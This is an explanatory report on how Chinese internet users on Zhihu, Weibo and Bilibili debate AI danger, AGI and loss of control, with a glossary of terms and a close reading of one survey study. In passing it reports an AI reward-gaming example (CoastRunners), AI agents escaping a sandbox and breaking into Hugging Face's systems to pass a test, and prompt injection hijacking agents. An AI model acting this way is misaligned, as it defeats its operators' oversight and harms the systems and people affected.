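# How users of Zhihu, Weibo and Bilibili argue about AI danger and AGI

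## What are these platforms, and what is being argued about?

Zhihu, Weibo and Bilibili are large Chinese platforms. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site, Weibo is a microblog and Bilibili is a video site. Ordinary users on all three argue about whether a future artificial intelligence (AI) system could escape human control, whether the people who warn of this are writing science fiction or selling something, and whom the technology will hurt first.

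The argument is older than ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) searched Zhihu for threads on AI ethics and AI morality, and the oldest it found dated from November 2014. More recently, Zhihu reported that long posts about AI rose 300% between the third quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, and that the number of authors from other fields who joined in rose 172%, according to *知乎三季度营收6.59亿元基本持平，营销服务收入同比增长5%重回正增长* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. These growth rates come without counts and cover AI posts of every kind, so they don't measure how many people were discussing danger.

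### Zhihu: long answers under a question

On Zhihu, a user posts a question and anyone else can answer it, often at essay length. The site ranks answers largely by readers' votes, and each answer has its own comment thread. A page headed "Will AI destroy humanity?" therefore tends to fill with rival essays on the question more than with replies between authors. The wording of the question matters a good deal, since everyone who answers has to accept it or use part of their answer to object to it.

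Questions on Zhihu also stay open, so an answer from 2016 can sit above one from 2026 if it has more votes. Authors can edit their answers later. Anyone who reads a Zhihu page as a record of opinion has to check the date on each answer.

The size of Zhihu's readership is harder to establish than that of the other two platforms. The company launched the site in 2011. 第一财经's *知乎2026年Q3财报* (2026) reports company results for the third quarter of 2026 that give 14.1 million subscribing members in an average month and more than a billion items of content in total. Subscribers pay, and most people who read Zhihu answers presumably do not, so the membership figure does not measure the whole audience. KrASIA's *Zhihu achieves profit milestone in 2025 despite declining revenue* reports that membership had fallen to 12.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, when users spent an average of a little over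 41 minutes a day on the site. In Zhihu's *2025 Environmental, Social and Governance Report*, the founder, Zhou Yuan, puts the number of "professional creators" at more than 80.3 million, which is surely too many for the phrase to mean credentialed experts.

More is known about who these users are, though the information is old. Mao and Shi-Kupfer, drawing on earlier analyses of the site, describe most Zhihu users as technology professionals, computer science students and other highly educated people; 53% were male, 33% were female and the rest had not stated a gender. They also categorized who wrote the posts in their own sample, which covered 124 questions with three answers each and ended in December 2020. Members of the general public wrote 65.3% of the posts, people with a self-declared industry background 16.1%, academics 14%, media accounts 3.2% and accounts with a government connection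 under 1%. Zhihu users commonly state their profession without giving a name, so readers usually cannot verify it.

### Weibo: short posts and the hot search

Weibo users write short public posts, which others repost, usually with a comment. A phrase between two hash signs becomes a hashtag, with a page that collects every post containing it. Weibo also publishes a ranking of trending topics, called the hot search (热搜). Many users will first see a story about AI there, as a line of a dozen characters among celebrity news and weather warnings.

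So the wording of a hashtag can contain a verdict on an event before most users have read about it. In an example from outside AI, Koetse (2026), in *The French Protests, Viewed from China*, counted more than 300 trending topics on Chinese apps about the unrest in France in October 2026, and one of the highest-ranking was "France is out of control" (法国失控了). Chinese users apply the same word for "out of control", 失控, to AI systems that escape their operators' control. Thousands of people can post under such a phrase without having chosen it, and some of them will disagree with it.

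Weibo reported 551 million monthly and 254 million daily users for September 2026, down from 578 million and 257 million a year earlier, according to *微博发布2026年Q3财报* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news desk. The monthly audience shrank by about 5%, while the daily one barely changed. 杨 (2026) reports in *微博三季度总营收27.58亿元，日活跃用户达2.54亿* that Weibo gave more room in the home feed to discussion of hot topics and to posts from people the user knows. Topic communities (超话) grew, but Weibo built their new features around entertainment, sport and games.

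None of these counts includes the age, schooling or occupation of the people counted. Given its size, Weibo probably comes closer to the general public than Zhihu does. Its users can also have an effect beyond the platform. Mao and Shi-Kupfer report that the Chinese AI company Megvii drew a wave of online criticism for a demonstration video, posted on Weibo, of a system for monitoring schoolchildren's faces and emotions. After the backlash, the Ministry of Education issued guidance on educational apps. The critics objected to what the system's makers intended it to do, and their objection did not depend on a theory of superintelligent machines.

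### Bilibili: videos with comments on top

Bilibili began with animation and games and now carries videos on nearly everything, including lectures, news commentary and subtitled foreign interviews. Its best-known feature is the bullet comment (弹幕), which a viewer types at a given moment in a video and which scrolls across the picture when others reach that moment. When a speaker claims that AI could end civilisation, the viewer sees other viewers' jokes, agreement and objections while hearing the claim.

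Bullet comments are short and hard to answer, so they suit reactions better than reasoning. They accumulate over time, and comments posted years apart scroll past together as if a crowd were watching at once. Longer replies go in an ordinary comment section below the video, where users can answer each other.

The argument there starts from whatever the uploader chose to present. An early example is a vlog in which a journalism student at Tsinghua University interviewed two young Megvii researchers about AI ethics. Mao and Shi-Kupfer say the video was popular and gave the writer of a widely shared article high hopes for the coming generation's interest in the subject.

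Bilibili's audience reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, with 394 million monthly users and nearly 124 million daily users, who spent an average of 121 minutes a day on it, according to Feng (2026), in *Bilibili net profit up 8pc in Q3, active users hit record high*. Weibo has about twice as many daily users. The totals cannot be added together because many people probably use more than one of these platforms. Bilibili's chief executive, Chen Rui, has called its users perhaps the youngest, most active and best educated in China, in remarks that appear in IT之家's *陈睿谈短内容冲击* (2026). He was presenting the company's results, and the remarks include no data. It is widely accepted that the audience is young, but Zhihu's founder might dispute that it is the best educated.

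### Access, moderation and verified accounts

Much of the argument concerns AI systems that the participants cannot openly use. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies whose models and warnings Chinese users often discuss, do not officially offer those models in mainland China. Some users reach them through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises where a connection comes from. *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki*, by Qian, examines beginners' material that explains how to subscribe to ChatGPT, including how to use a VPN. Other users know the models only from news reports, screenshots and videos. The platforms moderate what users post, and Mao and Shi-Kupfer note that the authorities and their helpers add overt propaganda and covert commentary, which limits what anyone can infer from the posts that remain. The platforms have strong reasons to comply with the authorities. Weibo's annual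 report for 2025 says the government has "significant oversight and discretion" over its business, and Zhihu lists among its honours an award from the national internet regulator for its part in a "Clean Internet" campaign. Verified accounts also post alongside ordinary users. On Weibo, a blue badge, the Blue V, marks the account of an institution such as a newspaper, a ministry or a company, and a gold badge, the Gold V, marks a verified individual with a large readership. A Blue V account can start a hashtag that ordinary users then post under, and a Gold V's post can reach more people than thousands of ordinary posts. Zhihu also has institutional accounts. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek among those writing about AI ethics there, with Tencent's research institute one of the most active.

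### AGI, superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI (通用人工智能), means a system able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. A chess program that beats every human does not qualify, because it can only play chess. There is no agreed test for AGI, so two users can agree about what a chatbot can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Superintelligence (超级智能, often written ASI) means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. People who expect AGI to lead to superintelligence usually reason that many copies of an AGI could do the work of AI researchers at once, and that each improved version would speed up the development of the next.

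In everyday Chinese, the term AGI is often used more loosely than this. Qian studied "Way to AGI", a wiki run by a Chinese community of AI hobbyists that claims eight million members. She found two articles about AGI as a concept, both by the same author, among the wiki's hundreds of documents. She judged three of the 129 foreign information sources it recommends to be explicitly focused on AGI. Most of the material teaches people to build simple chatbots and make money from them. Qian concludes that for these hobbyists the term stands for the glamour of Silicon Valley and the hope of quick income. She also mentions an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that the place is all about bubbles. The wiki is on a different platform, and its members are not a sample of Zhihu's or Weibo's users, but her findings are a good reason not to assume that someone who writes "AGI" in a post means a human-level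 machine.

Alignment (对齐) is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Makers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they train the system on something they can measure and hope that the two coincide. In 2016 OpenAI researchers described a program they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win the race, but they rewarded it for its score, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, hitting them repeatedly, while its boat caught fire and rammed other boats. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

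The boat is a failure of alignment, but it was harmless because the researchers could see the problem on the screen and end the run. Loss of control (失控) means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. The boat's mistake could become a loss of control only if the system were able to hide what it was doing or prevent people from switching it off. Alarmed and sceptical users disagree mainly about whether future systems will have both the ability and any reason to do so.

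*AI 2027*, which comes up in this debate under its English title, is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues. In it, a fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its research and reaches superintelligence in 2027, while China steals one of its models and races to catch up. In one of the two endings, the race continues and a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the American company slows down, restores human oversight and builds a system controlled by a small group of people. Because the scenario is a forecast written as a story, readers can dispute its dates, the role it gives China, or the choice to present a forecast this way.

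### Three camps

This report names the main positions, though users do not sort themselves this way. The alarmed camp consists of users who take seriously the possibility that AI may escape control or displace humanity. Their reasoning holds only if AI becomes far more capable than people, its goals differ from what its makers intended, and people cannot correct it in time.

Sceptical users engage with that reasoning but reject one of its premises. Some may grant that a misaligned superintelligence would be deadly but hold that chatbots trained on text will never become one. Others may expect one in a century and see no reason to worry now.

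The dismissive camp rejects the warning because of where it comes from or what it resembles. To them, the danger is an advertisement for a powerful product, a pretext for keeping technology from China, or the plot of a film. This does not refute the alarmed camp's argument, since a company can profit from a true warning. But the reasoning is not foolish for people who cannot easily test an American model themselves and must judge a claim about it partly by who is making it.

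A user may hold parts of several of these positions. The same person can call a company's latest warning a sales pitch, doubt that present systems are anywhere near AGI, and still expect the AI systems of 2050 to escape their owners' control. The labels also don't measure how worried someone is about AI in general. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator may count as dismissive because she finds talk of human extinction ridiculous, but she may well be angrier about AI than anyone in the alarmed camp.

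## What words do Chinese internet users have for AI danger?

Chinese users argue about AI danger using words from news headlines, video games, science fiction and computer security. Readers who rely on the dictionary meanings can misjudge who is worried and about what. Most of the dated examples below are headlines, blog posts and magazine essays, and only a few are posts by ordinary users. They show that a word was in use on a given date, but not how common it was.

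The oldest example is from a discussion in the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2017). Several date from April 2025, when Chinese writers responded to *AI 2027* within three days of its publication. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) quotes Weibo users on the fashion for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions.

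Most of the rest come from arguments about whether AI is conscious or from coverage of AI incidents. In the consciousness debate, *AI意识觉醒时刻* (陈, 2026) discusses research by Anthropic, and *人工智能有意识么？这是一个伪命题* (2026), from the account 图灵人工智能, rejects the question altogether. *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (新浪网, 2026), on the Sina news portal, relays the views of Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, on the Hugging Face incident. *AI失控，反噬开始* (贺, 2026) is a critical essay about the incident in the magazine 南风窗, and ChinaTalk's *china on the hugging face incident* translates Chinese reactions into English. *OpenAI最强大模型遭停训，多起AI失控事件曝光* (林, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had halted training of its strongest model.

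The third column gives the camp whose argument each expression usually suits, though individual writers cross over.

| Expression | Pinyin and literal meaning | Who uses it, and what it implies | Dated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 失控 | shīkòng, "lose control" | All camps. Something has stopped obeying, perhaps only for a while | 林, 29 September 2026 |
| 逃逸 | táoyì, "escape" | Alarmed users and security specialists. The system was in confinement and got out | 新浪网, 27 July 2026 |
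| 反噬 | fǎnshì, "bite back" | Alarmed users and critics of AI companies. Makers suffer from what they made | 贺, 29 July 2026 |
| 觉醒 | juéxǐng, "awaken" | Alarmed and sceptical users. Danger begins when a machine becomes conscious | 陈, 14 July 2026 |
| 伪命题 | wěi mìngtí, "false proposition" | Sceptical users. The question makes no sense as posed | 图灵人工智能, 29 November 2026 |
| 硅基生命 and 碳基生命 | guījī shēngmìng and tànjī shēngmìng, "silicon-based life" and "carbon-based life" | Alarmed users and those who welcome machine successors. Machines and humans are two forms of life | 文汇报, 19 July 2017 |
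| 执剑人 | zhíjiànrén, "person who holds the sword" | Mostly dismissive users. AI companies have appointed themselves humanity's guardians | 贺, 29 July 2026 |
| 创世论 | chuàngshìlùn, "theory of the world's creation" | Mostly dismissive users. AI companies talk as if they were gods | 贺, 29 July 2026 |
| 末日时间表 | mòrì shíjiānbiǎo, "doomsday timetable" | Alarmed users and headline writers. The end has a date | Headline on Sina Finance, 4 April 2025 |
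| 人类成NPC | rénlèi chéng NPC, "humans become NPCs" | Alarmed users and headline writers. People no longer affect events | The same headline, 4 April 2025 |
| 唬人 | hǔrén, "scare or bluff people" | Dismissive users. The warning is for effect | Post on Tencent News, 6 April 2025 |
| 科幻 | kēhuàn, "science fiction" | Usually dismissive users. The warning belongs to a genre of stories | Title on the developers' site Juejin, 5 April 2025 |
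| 脑洞大开 | nǎodòng dàkāi, "brain hole wide open" | Amused onlookers. The idea is wild and may be worth hearing | Title of a Bilibili video, 5 April 2025 |
| 东大 | Dōngdà, "East Big" | Any camp. The writer means China and would prefer not to name it | Personal blog, 4 April 2025 |
| 救场 | jiùchǎng, "rescue the show" | Users who take pride in Chinese models. American AI failed and Chinese AI stepped in | 贺, 29 July 2026 |
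| 养龙虾 | yǎng lóngxiā, "raise a lobster" | People who run AI agents. The agent is a pet with a large appetite | Global Voices, April 2026 |
| 怕掉队 | pà diàoduì, "afraid of falling behind" | People worried about work. The danger is in not using AI | Weibo post in Global Voices, April 2026 |
| 安全 | ānquán, "safety" or "security" | All camps. The meaning depends on the context | CCTV commentary in ChinaTalk, 30 August 2026 |

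### Losing control, escaping and biting back

失控 can describe events that involve no machine, as the hashtag about France shows. When 林 put "AI失控事件" (AI loss-of-control incidents) in a headline, the word did not imply a belief that machines may displace humanity. It is also weaker than "loss of control" in the strict sense, since Hugging Face contained the July break-in and OpenAI halted its training.

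The word 失控 doesn't specify who is at fault. In "AI失控" the AI is the grammatical subject. But according to ChinaTalk, state-led channels on Weibo amplified a hashtag that translates as "OpenAI lost control of its model", which blames the company. 贺 extends the word beyond runaway machines and suggests that the real 失控 may happen when somebody signs a commercial contract. The essay is referring to Google's military AI agreement with the Pentagon, after which the researcher Alex Turner left Google DeepMind.

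The more specific 逃逸 is also a technical term, which security specialists use for a program that gets out of a sandbox, the isolated environment where engineers test it. 贺 prefers 失控出逃, which ends in a verb for people who flee. But a few words later 贺 writes that the models broke out to 抄小抄, to copy from a crib sheet, as a pupil might in an exam. The cheating pupil is a better comparison than the fugitive, because OpenAI had set the models a test and they were trying to pass it.

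反噬 suggests an animal that turns on its keeper. In the essay *AI失控，反噬开始* ("AI loses control, the biting back begins"), it refers to the companies' own myth turning on them, not to machines turning on people, as the title seems to imply. The companies had told the public that AI was safe in their hands, and the incident damaged that claim.

### Doomsday, bluff and science fiction

The AI news outlet 新智元 used both 末日时间表 ("doomsday timetable") and 人类成NPC ("humans become NPCs") in its headline about *AI 2027*. "Timetable" suggests a fixed course of events, although the scenario has two endings. An NPC, or non-player character, is a video game figure who follows a script and cannot change the plot. The phrase implies that people will become irrelevant, which is much milder than the scenario's worse ending.

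"Doomsday timetable" also appeared that day in the title of a Weibo post. Several Chinese writers said the scenario was 76 pages long, though it has 71, so they were probably copying from one another. A striking phrase may spread more because one headline was successful than because people share a fear.

Words that sound dismissive don't always signal dismissal. The blogger 柳胖胖 called *AI 2027* 唬人 but still thought it worth reading. Zhihu users who called it "semi-science fiction" did mean to reject it. But the Juejin post with "a science fiction article" in its title was among the more faithful Chinese summaries, and it covered the theft of an American model and the rivalry over Taiwan. The writer may have used the label as cover, since some things are safer to say about a story than about a forecast.

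脑洞 (literally "brain hole") means a flight of imagination. The phrase 脑洞大开, which has no exact English equivalent, can be admiring, mocking or both. The Bilibili uploader 7okis paired it in a title with 兵棋推演 (bīngqí tuīyǎn), a military wargame exercise, so the title presents the scenario as both a wild idea and a professional simulation.

Unlike the other terms, 东大 is a way to avoid naming China. The blogger Liu Wei used it in a post that described Chinese spies stealing American AI models. It may help a writer get past a keyword filter, but people also use it as a joke or out of affection. It is also an ordinary abbreviation for several universities, including the University of Tokyo, so it is a poor search term.

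### Silicon life and the swordholder

Human bodies are built on carbon chemistry and computer chips on silicon. Calling people 碳基生命 ("carbon-based life") and AI 硅基生命 ("silicon-based life") implies that a machine can be alive, which makes the replacement of people by machines sound like evolution. Mao and Shi-Kupfer quote a Zhihu user, writing no later than 2020, who was not afraid of AI because he thought the human body was too fragile and civilisation could probably last 100,000 years only by moving "from carbon-based to silicon-based". Wantsong Blog's *硅基生命的黎明* ("The dawn of silicon-based life", 2026) argues that AI is already a conscious living being.

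Others use the pair but resist what it implies. In the 文汇报 discussion, a speaker named 于海 (Yu Hai) put the "life" of silicon-based life in quotation marks. He granted that silicon algorithms might manage most carbon-based people, whose habits are fairly mechanical. But he thought the algorithms could not manage the few people whose minds obey no algorithm, and that these few had invented AI.

执剑人 (Swordholder) comes from Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* trilogy. The Swordholder is one person with a switch that would expose both Earth and its alien enemies' world to destruction, and this threat keeps the aliens away. The public then chooses a new Swordholder who cannot bring herself to use the switch, and the aliens attack. Chinese readers who know the books will associate the word with both the power of the office and the folly of trusting one person with it.

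贺 applies it to American AI companies. They warn that AI could change humanity's fate and conclude that it must not fall into irresponsible hands, implying that they should control it themselves. In the essay, 贺 calls their wider story 创世论, which is also the Chinese word for creationism. 贺 attacks the people who give the warning but does not deny the danger, and writes that the problem is getting worse. 玉渊谭天, a commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV, made a similar charge against Anthropic in August 2026 under the name 美国病 (Měiguó bìng), "American disease".

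Users also take names from films and television. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found Zhihu users citing *The Matrix*, *Upgrade* and the series *Black Mirror*. Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, is 天网 (Tiānwǎng) in Chinese, which is also the name of a Chinese police network of surveillance cameras, so a post about the dangers of 天网 may be about police surveillance rather than robots.

救场 is a theatre word for stepping in when a performance is about to collapse. Writers used it because Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after American models refused to help analyse the attack. The word implies that GLM-5.2 helped during the attack, and 贺 credits the model with blocking it. Hugging Face's head of machine learning said the model had helped the company contain the attack quickly. ChinaTalk concludes that the company used the model mostly to investigate afterwards,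 so 救场 is probably an exaggeration.

### Does 安全 mean safety or security?

English speakers usually distinguish a safe system, which does no harm, from a secure one, which resists attackers. Chinese uses 安全 for both, as in 食品安全 (food safety) and 国家安全 (national security). "AI安全" can therefore mean keeping a superintelligence under control or keeping a customer's data private.

Professional translators also disagree about how to translate 安全. In its August commentary, 玉渊谭天 complained that the United States treats cheap, open Chinese models as 安全 threats. The newsletter Sinocism translated the word as "security". ChinaTalk argued for "safety", because the passage goes on to say that an American company with the power to write the rules would always put its competitors on the "unsafe" side. The passage reads mainly as a complaint about trade restrictions if the word is "security", but "safety"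 makes it also a claim about who may define dangerous AI. The Chinese author did not have to choose, because 安全 covers both meanings.

When ordinary users write about whether AI is 安全 ("safe" or "secure"), they are often more likely to mean the word in its everyday sense. In early 2026 many people installed OpenClaw, an AI agent with a lobster logo, and called this 养龙虾 ("raising a lobster"). Global Voices reports that a badly instructed agent could delete emails in bulk or leak business secrets. The authorities warned of malicious add-ons and of prompt injection, in which instructions on a web page trick the agent into tasks its owner never authorised. Many users then switched to Chinese versions, which they thought safer. A post from those weeks about whether a lobster is 安全 most likely concerns files and passwords.

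The Weibo blogger Yuan Guoxing complained that running a lobster on a cheap Chinese model cost 30 to 80 yuan a month, and that a top foreign model could cost hundreds of yuan a day. He wrote that people who had installed a lobster were afraid they couldn't afford it, and those who hadn't were afraid of falling behind (怕掉队).

The words near "AI安全" can help show whether a post is about security or safety. 漏洞 (lòudòng, a software vulnerability) and 泄露 (xièlòu, a leak) point to security, while 对齐 (duìqí, alignment) points to safety. This method does not work for the Hugging Face incident, which involved both, because the agents acted against their makers' wishes by exploiting vulnerabilities. The incident also suited companies that sell security. The 新浪网 article moves from Zhou's warnings about runaway agents to 360's own products, including one that, according to the article, found more than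 6,000 vulnerabilities. A count of posts containing "AI安全" would combine safety, security and product promotion.

### Does a dangerous AI have to wake up?

觉醒 (awakening), when said of a machine, means that it has become conscious. Users who ask whether AI has awakened often assume that a machine without consciousness is harmless. Yu Hai stated this assumption in 文汇报, after an engineer asked him about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings would end the organic human species. Yu agreed with Harari that machines so far had intelligence and no consciousness. But he said the prediction made sense only if the inorganic beings were conscious, so it failed.

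The technical argument for danger contradicts that last step. The program that played CoastRunners did not need to be aware of anything to drive its boat in circles. A more capable system may break into somebody else's computers if that is the best way to get a high score, whether or not it experiences anything.

Zhou Hongyi made the same distinction after the Hugging Face incident. According to 新浪网, he objected that the public had confused the incident with 觉醒反叛 (juéxǐng fǎnpàn), the awakening and rebellion of science fiction. He called it 目标驱动型失控 (mùbiāo qūdòng xíng shīkòng), "goal-driven loss of control", meaning that the agents had no malice but nobody could predict what they would do. Zhou has a commercial interest, but 贺, who has none, also writes that the escape does not mean AI has awakened. 贺 is worried because the models can now break a task into steps, find a route and affect real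 systems.

Alarmed users often also treat consciousness as the test of whether AI is dangerous. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that Zhihu users who feared for human autonomy frequently imagined a strong AI with self-consciousness that would manipulate people. Critics can attack this view by denying that AI can become conscious. 新浪网's *人工智能（AI）真有可能觉醒自我意识吗* (2026) relays a blogger's argument that AI will never awaken to a human kind of self-awareness because language models only continue a text by probability, lack a living thing's ability to produce and maintain itself, and cannot form a sense of meaning. Even if the blogger is right, AI can still do harm. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before the article appeared on 6 August 2026.

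Some posts about 觉醒 (awakening) concern consciousness rather than danger. 陈 used the word in a headline about an Anthropic paper on a "global workspace" in language models. That term comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many of its processes at once. The headline also asks whether large models dream of electric sheep, a reference to Philip K. Dick's novel. A user can agree with 图灵人工智能 that AI consciousness is a 伪命题 (false proposition) and still think that an AI agent might escape its sandbox.

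## What did Zhihu users fear from AI before ChatGPT?

Before ChatGPT, Zhihu users who wrote about the ethics of AI seem to have worried most about its effect on humanity as a whole, then about jobs. This ranking comes from Mao and Shi-Kupfer, whose sample ends nearly two years before ChatGPT. One of their central numbers is probably a misprint, so the ranking needs checking.

### How the study worked

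Mao and Shi-Kupfer found 1,123 Zhihu threads through two Chinese search engines, Baidu and later Sogou. After removing duplicates, threads with fewer than three answers, one-sentence questions, and answers that were very short or off topic, they had 372 posts. For comparison they collected 395 articles from WeChat, a messaging app where people and organisations also publish articles to subscribers. They searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", so their sample favours people who already think of AI as an ethical matter and could easily miss someone who wrote only that robots would take over.

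The two researchers coded the posts by hand, recording the type of author, whether the author saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, and up to three reasons and three recommendations. They both coded the same 20 items from each platform and compared results until they agreed. They then apparently took one platform each, so some of the difference between Zhihu and WeChat may come from how each researcher interpreted the posts.

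Most of the Zhihu posts came from the "general public", a category that includes anonymous and unverified authors and anyone whose profile was blank or uninformative. Some may be engineers who hadn't said what they did. On WeChat, researchers wrote 47.1% of the articles and the general public wrote 6.3%, so comparing the two platforms is roughly comparing the public with professionals.

On Zhihu, 38.7% of posts focused on the risks of AI, 35.5% were neutral, 19.4% were positive and 6.5% made no assessment. The neutral posts usually mentioned both good and bad effects. The first two groups differed by only about 12 posts.

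Zhihu users were hardly more alarmed than the professionals on WeChat, and they were about twice as likely to be hopeful. Among posts that made an assessment, about 41% on Zhihu and 38% on WeChat focused on risk, while about 21% on Zhihu and 10% on WeChat were positive. The shares for all WeChat articles are lower, at 27.1% focused on risk and 7.1% positive, because 28.1% of the articles made no assessment. Many of those were academic papers.

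### Was humanity's future the biggest concern?

Mao and Shi-Kupfer sorted the concerns into nine categories and gave percentages for eight of them in their text.

| Concern | Zhihu | WeChat | What Zhihu users wrote about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 9.1% as printed, probably wrong | 10.3% | AI as a threat to the species or to human nature |
| Jobs | 11.7% | 8% | Jobs lost, and how many new ones would appear |
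| Inequality | 9.4% | 8.7% | AI in the hands of a few powerful actors |
| Autonomy | 9.4% | 7.4% | A self-conscious AI that manipulates people |
| Bias | 4.7% | 16.1% | Racist and sexist remarks by Microsoft's chatbots |
| Responsibility | 4.1% | 18.1% | Liability for self-driving cars |
| Privacy | 2.9% | 16.5% | Seldom raised |
| Opaque systems | 2.3% | 5.6% | Seldom raised |

The 9.1% for humanity is hard to believe. The paper calls jobs the second most frequent concern on Zhihu, but no other percentage is higher than the 11.7% for jobs. In a summary of the study published in January 2022, Mao also wrote that Zhihu users emphasised society-level concerns, "especially concerns for the future of humanity", which would be odd if humanity ranked behind jobs, inequality and autonomy.

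The totals are also wrong. The eight WeChat figures add up to 90.7%, which leaves 9.3% for the ninth category, but the eight Zhihu figures add up to only 53.6%. A ninth category with the remaining 46.4% would have been by far the biggest concern on Zhihu, and would hardly have been left out of the paper's discussion.

The 9.1% figure is most likely missing a digit and should be 49.1%. The other seven Zhihu percentages all correspond to whole numbers of concerns out of 171, the smallest total for which this works. Jobs, for instance, would be 20 concerns. No whole number out of 171 gives 9.1%, since 15 gives 8.8% and 16 gives 9.4%, but 84 gives 49.1%. That would leave 11 concerns, or 6.4%, for the ninth category, which fits the paper's statements that jobs came second and opaque systems last. The text also cites the wrong chart for the list of concerns, so another editing mistake would not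 be surprising.

However, 49.1% is a reconstruction, and a larger total, such as 342, would allow 9.1%. The paper's data are available on request and could settle which figure is correct. Until then, it is reasonable to rely on the order (humanity first, jobs second) but not on the figure for humanity.

The category behind the 49.1% figure combines two fears, so even if the figure is confirmed, it would not mean that half the concerns were about extinction. Some users thought AI might surpass people and threaten the human species. Others thought it would change what people are like, by isolating them from each other, taking over human activities, or removing compassion from care and teaching. The paper doesn't include separate post counts for the two fears. Some of the fear of very powerful AI is also counted in the autonomy category.

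### From Hawking to AlphaGo

The oldest posts date from the time of famous foreign warnings about AI. In 2014, as Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* recounts, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A Zhihu user asked how to view Hawking's claim "from the perspective of information science"; Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite an answer from 2015. In a 2014 thread, a user asked more directly, "Are you afraid of artificial intelligence? Why?"

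Fears that AI would surpass people and threaten the human race were particularly common on Zhihu before 2018. In a 2017 thread about the dangers of AI for human development, users worried that AI might become "hostile" or "evil", or overtake humans. The later threads that the study cites are more often about work and power. One from 2018 is about whether AI could completely replace people who do mental work. Another, from 2019, is about who should oversee AI ethics after reports that Amazon's voice assistant had urged its owner to commit suicide.

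This may reflect a real change in what users feared, but the study gives no yearly counts and cites only selected threads. The dates are also approximate. Zhihu did not display when a question was posted, so the dates come from search engines, which recorded the date of a thread's top answer. For example, a thread about the disagreement between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg over AI appears under 2020, although they argued about it in 2017.

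There is little dated evidence of how Zhihu users reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by three games to none in May 2017. The only post about AlphaGo that Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite is a WeChat article about AI and "spiritual civilization".

Press reports from May 2017 describe Weibo users or Chinese internet users in general. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, reported that Ke lost one game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Some users mocked him for his earlier boasting, but most supported him, and some called him a hero. *Chinese Fans Trash Blackout As Google AI Wins Again* (Martin, 2017) described anger at a government ban on live coverage of the match. The strong feelings in both reports were about the player or the broadcast,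 and Zhihu's essay writers may well have written about other things.

Chinese readers could find the larger argument elsewhere. In April 2017 Hawking gave a video speech for a technology conference in Beijing and answered questions from Chinese scientists, investors and internet users, according to the science publication 知识分子 (2017). He said powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. A few months later *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017), an article in the Chinese journal 科技导报, described opinion on the threat from AI as polarized. It opened with the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thought the greatest present threat was to the world's economic balance and the distribution of power between countries.

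### Films as evidence, and two kinds of AI

According to Mao and Shi-Kupfer, Zhihu users seldom cited foreign research. They referred more often to American-made science fiction, mostly when writing about their fears. The study names three works, which don't all raise the same fear. In *The Matrix*, machines have defeated humanity and keep people in a simulated world. In *Upgrade*, a computer chip lets a paralysed man move again but ends up controlling him. *Black Mirror* is mostly about what people do to each other with new devices.

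*Upgrade* makes it easy to picture a sequence of events fairly close to the one that worries AI researchers, in which a system proves useful, its owner gives it more control, and he learns its goal only when he can no longer stop it. A film can't show that this is likely, and a sceptic can reply that the chip has a motive only because a scriptwriter gave it one. The professionals on WeChat also borrowed from fiction. The set of principles they cited most often was the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories, though they also cited the European Union's ethics guidelines and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

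Zhihu users who knew the technology commonly distinguished between weak and strong AI. Weak AI (弱人工智能) handles particular tasks, such as recognising faces or playing Go. Strong AI is roughly an older name for AGI. The distinction often supported the neutral view that people can control the direction of AI development. If every existing system is weak, its effects depend on the people who use it, and there is still time to decide whether to build anything stronger.

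This is a good answer to someone who thinks a face-recognition system is about to rebel. It is a much weaker answer to fears about strong AI, because people's control of weak systems is poor evidence that they could control a strong one. Some users saw that the important decision was whether to build strong AI. In a 2019 thread, a user asked whether AI research needed forbidden zones, like those in genetics, to stop anyone from creating a strong AI with human-like emotions. The comparison was topical because the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of gene-edited babies in November 2018.

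The belief that people would stop in time also appeared outside Zhihu. At the 2017 forum in 文汇报, Yu Hai said nobody could predict whether engineers could give silicon "life" a human heart, but he trusted future generations not to let their own creation destroy them.

### Jobs, and who owns the machines

Work was the most common practical subject on Zhihu. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that 16.4% of posts discussed AI and labour, while 5.4% discussed self-driving cars and hardly any discussed military uses. Many users thought AI would inevitably eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about how many new ones it would create and whether people should want less paid work. Several weighed the losses of particular groups against the "progress of society" or the "liberation of the people" from tedious labour.

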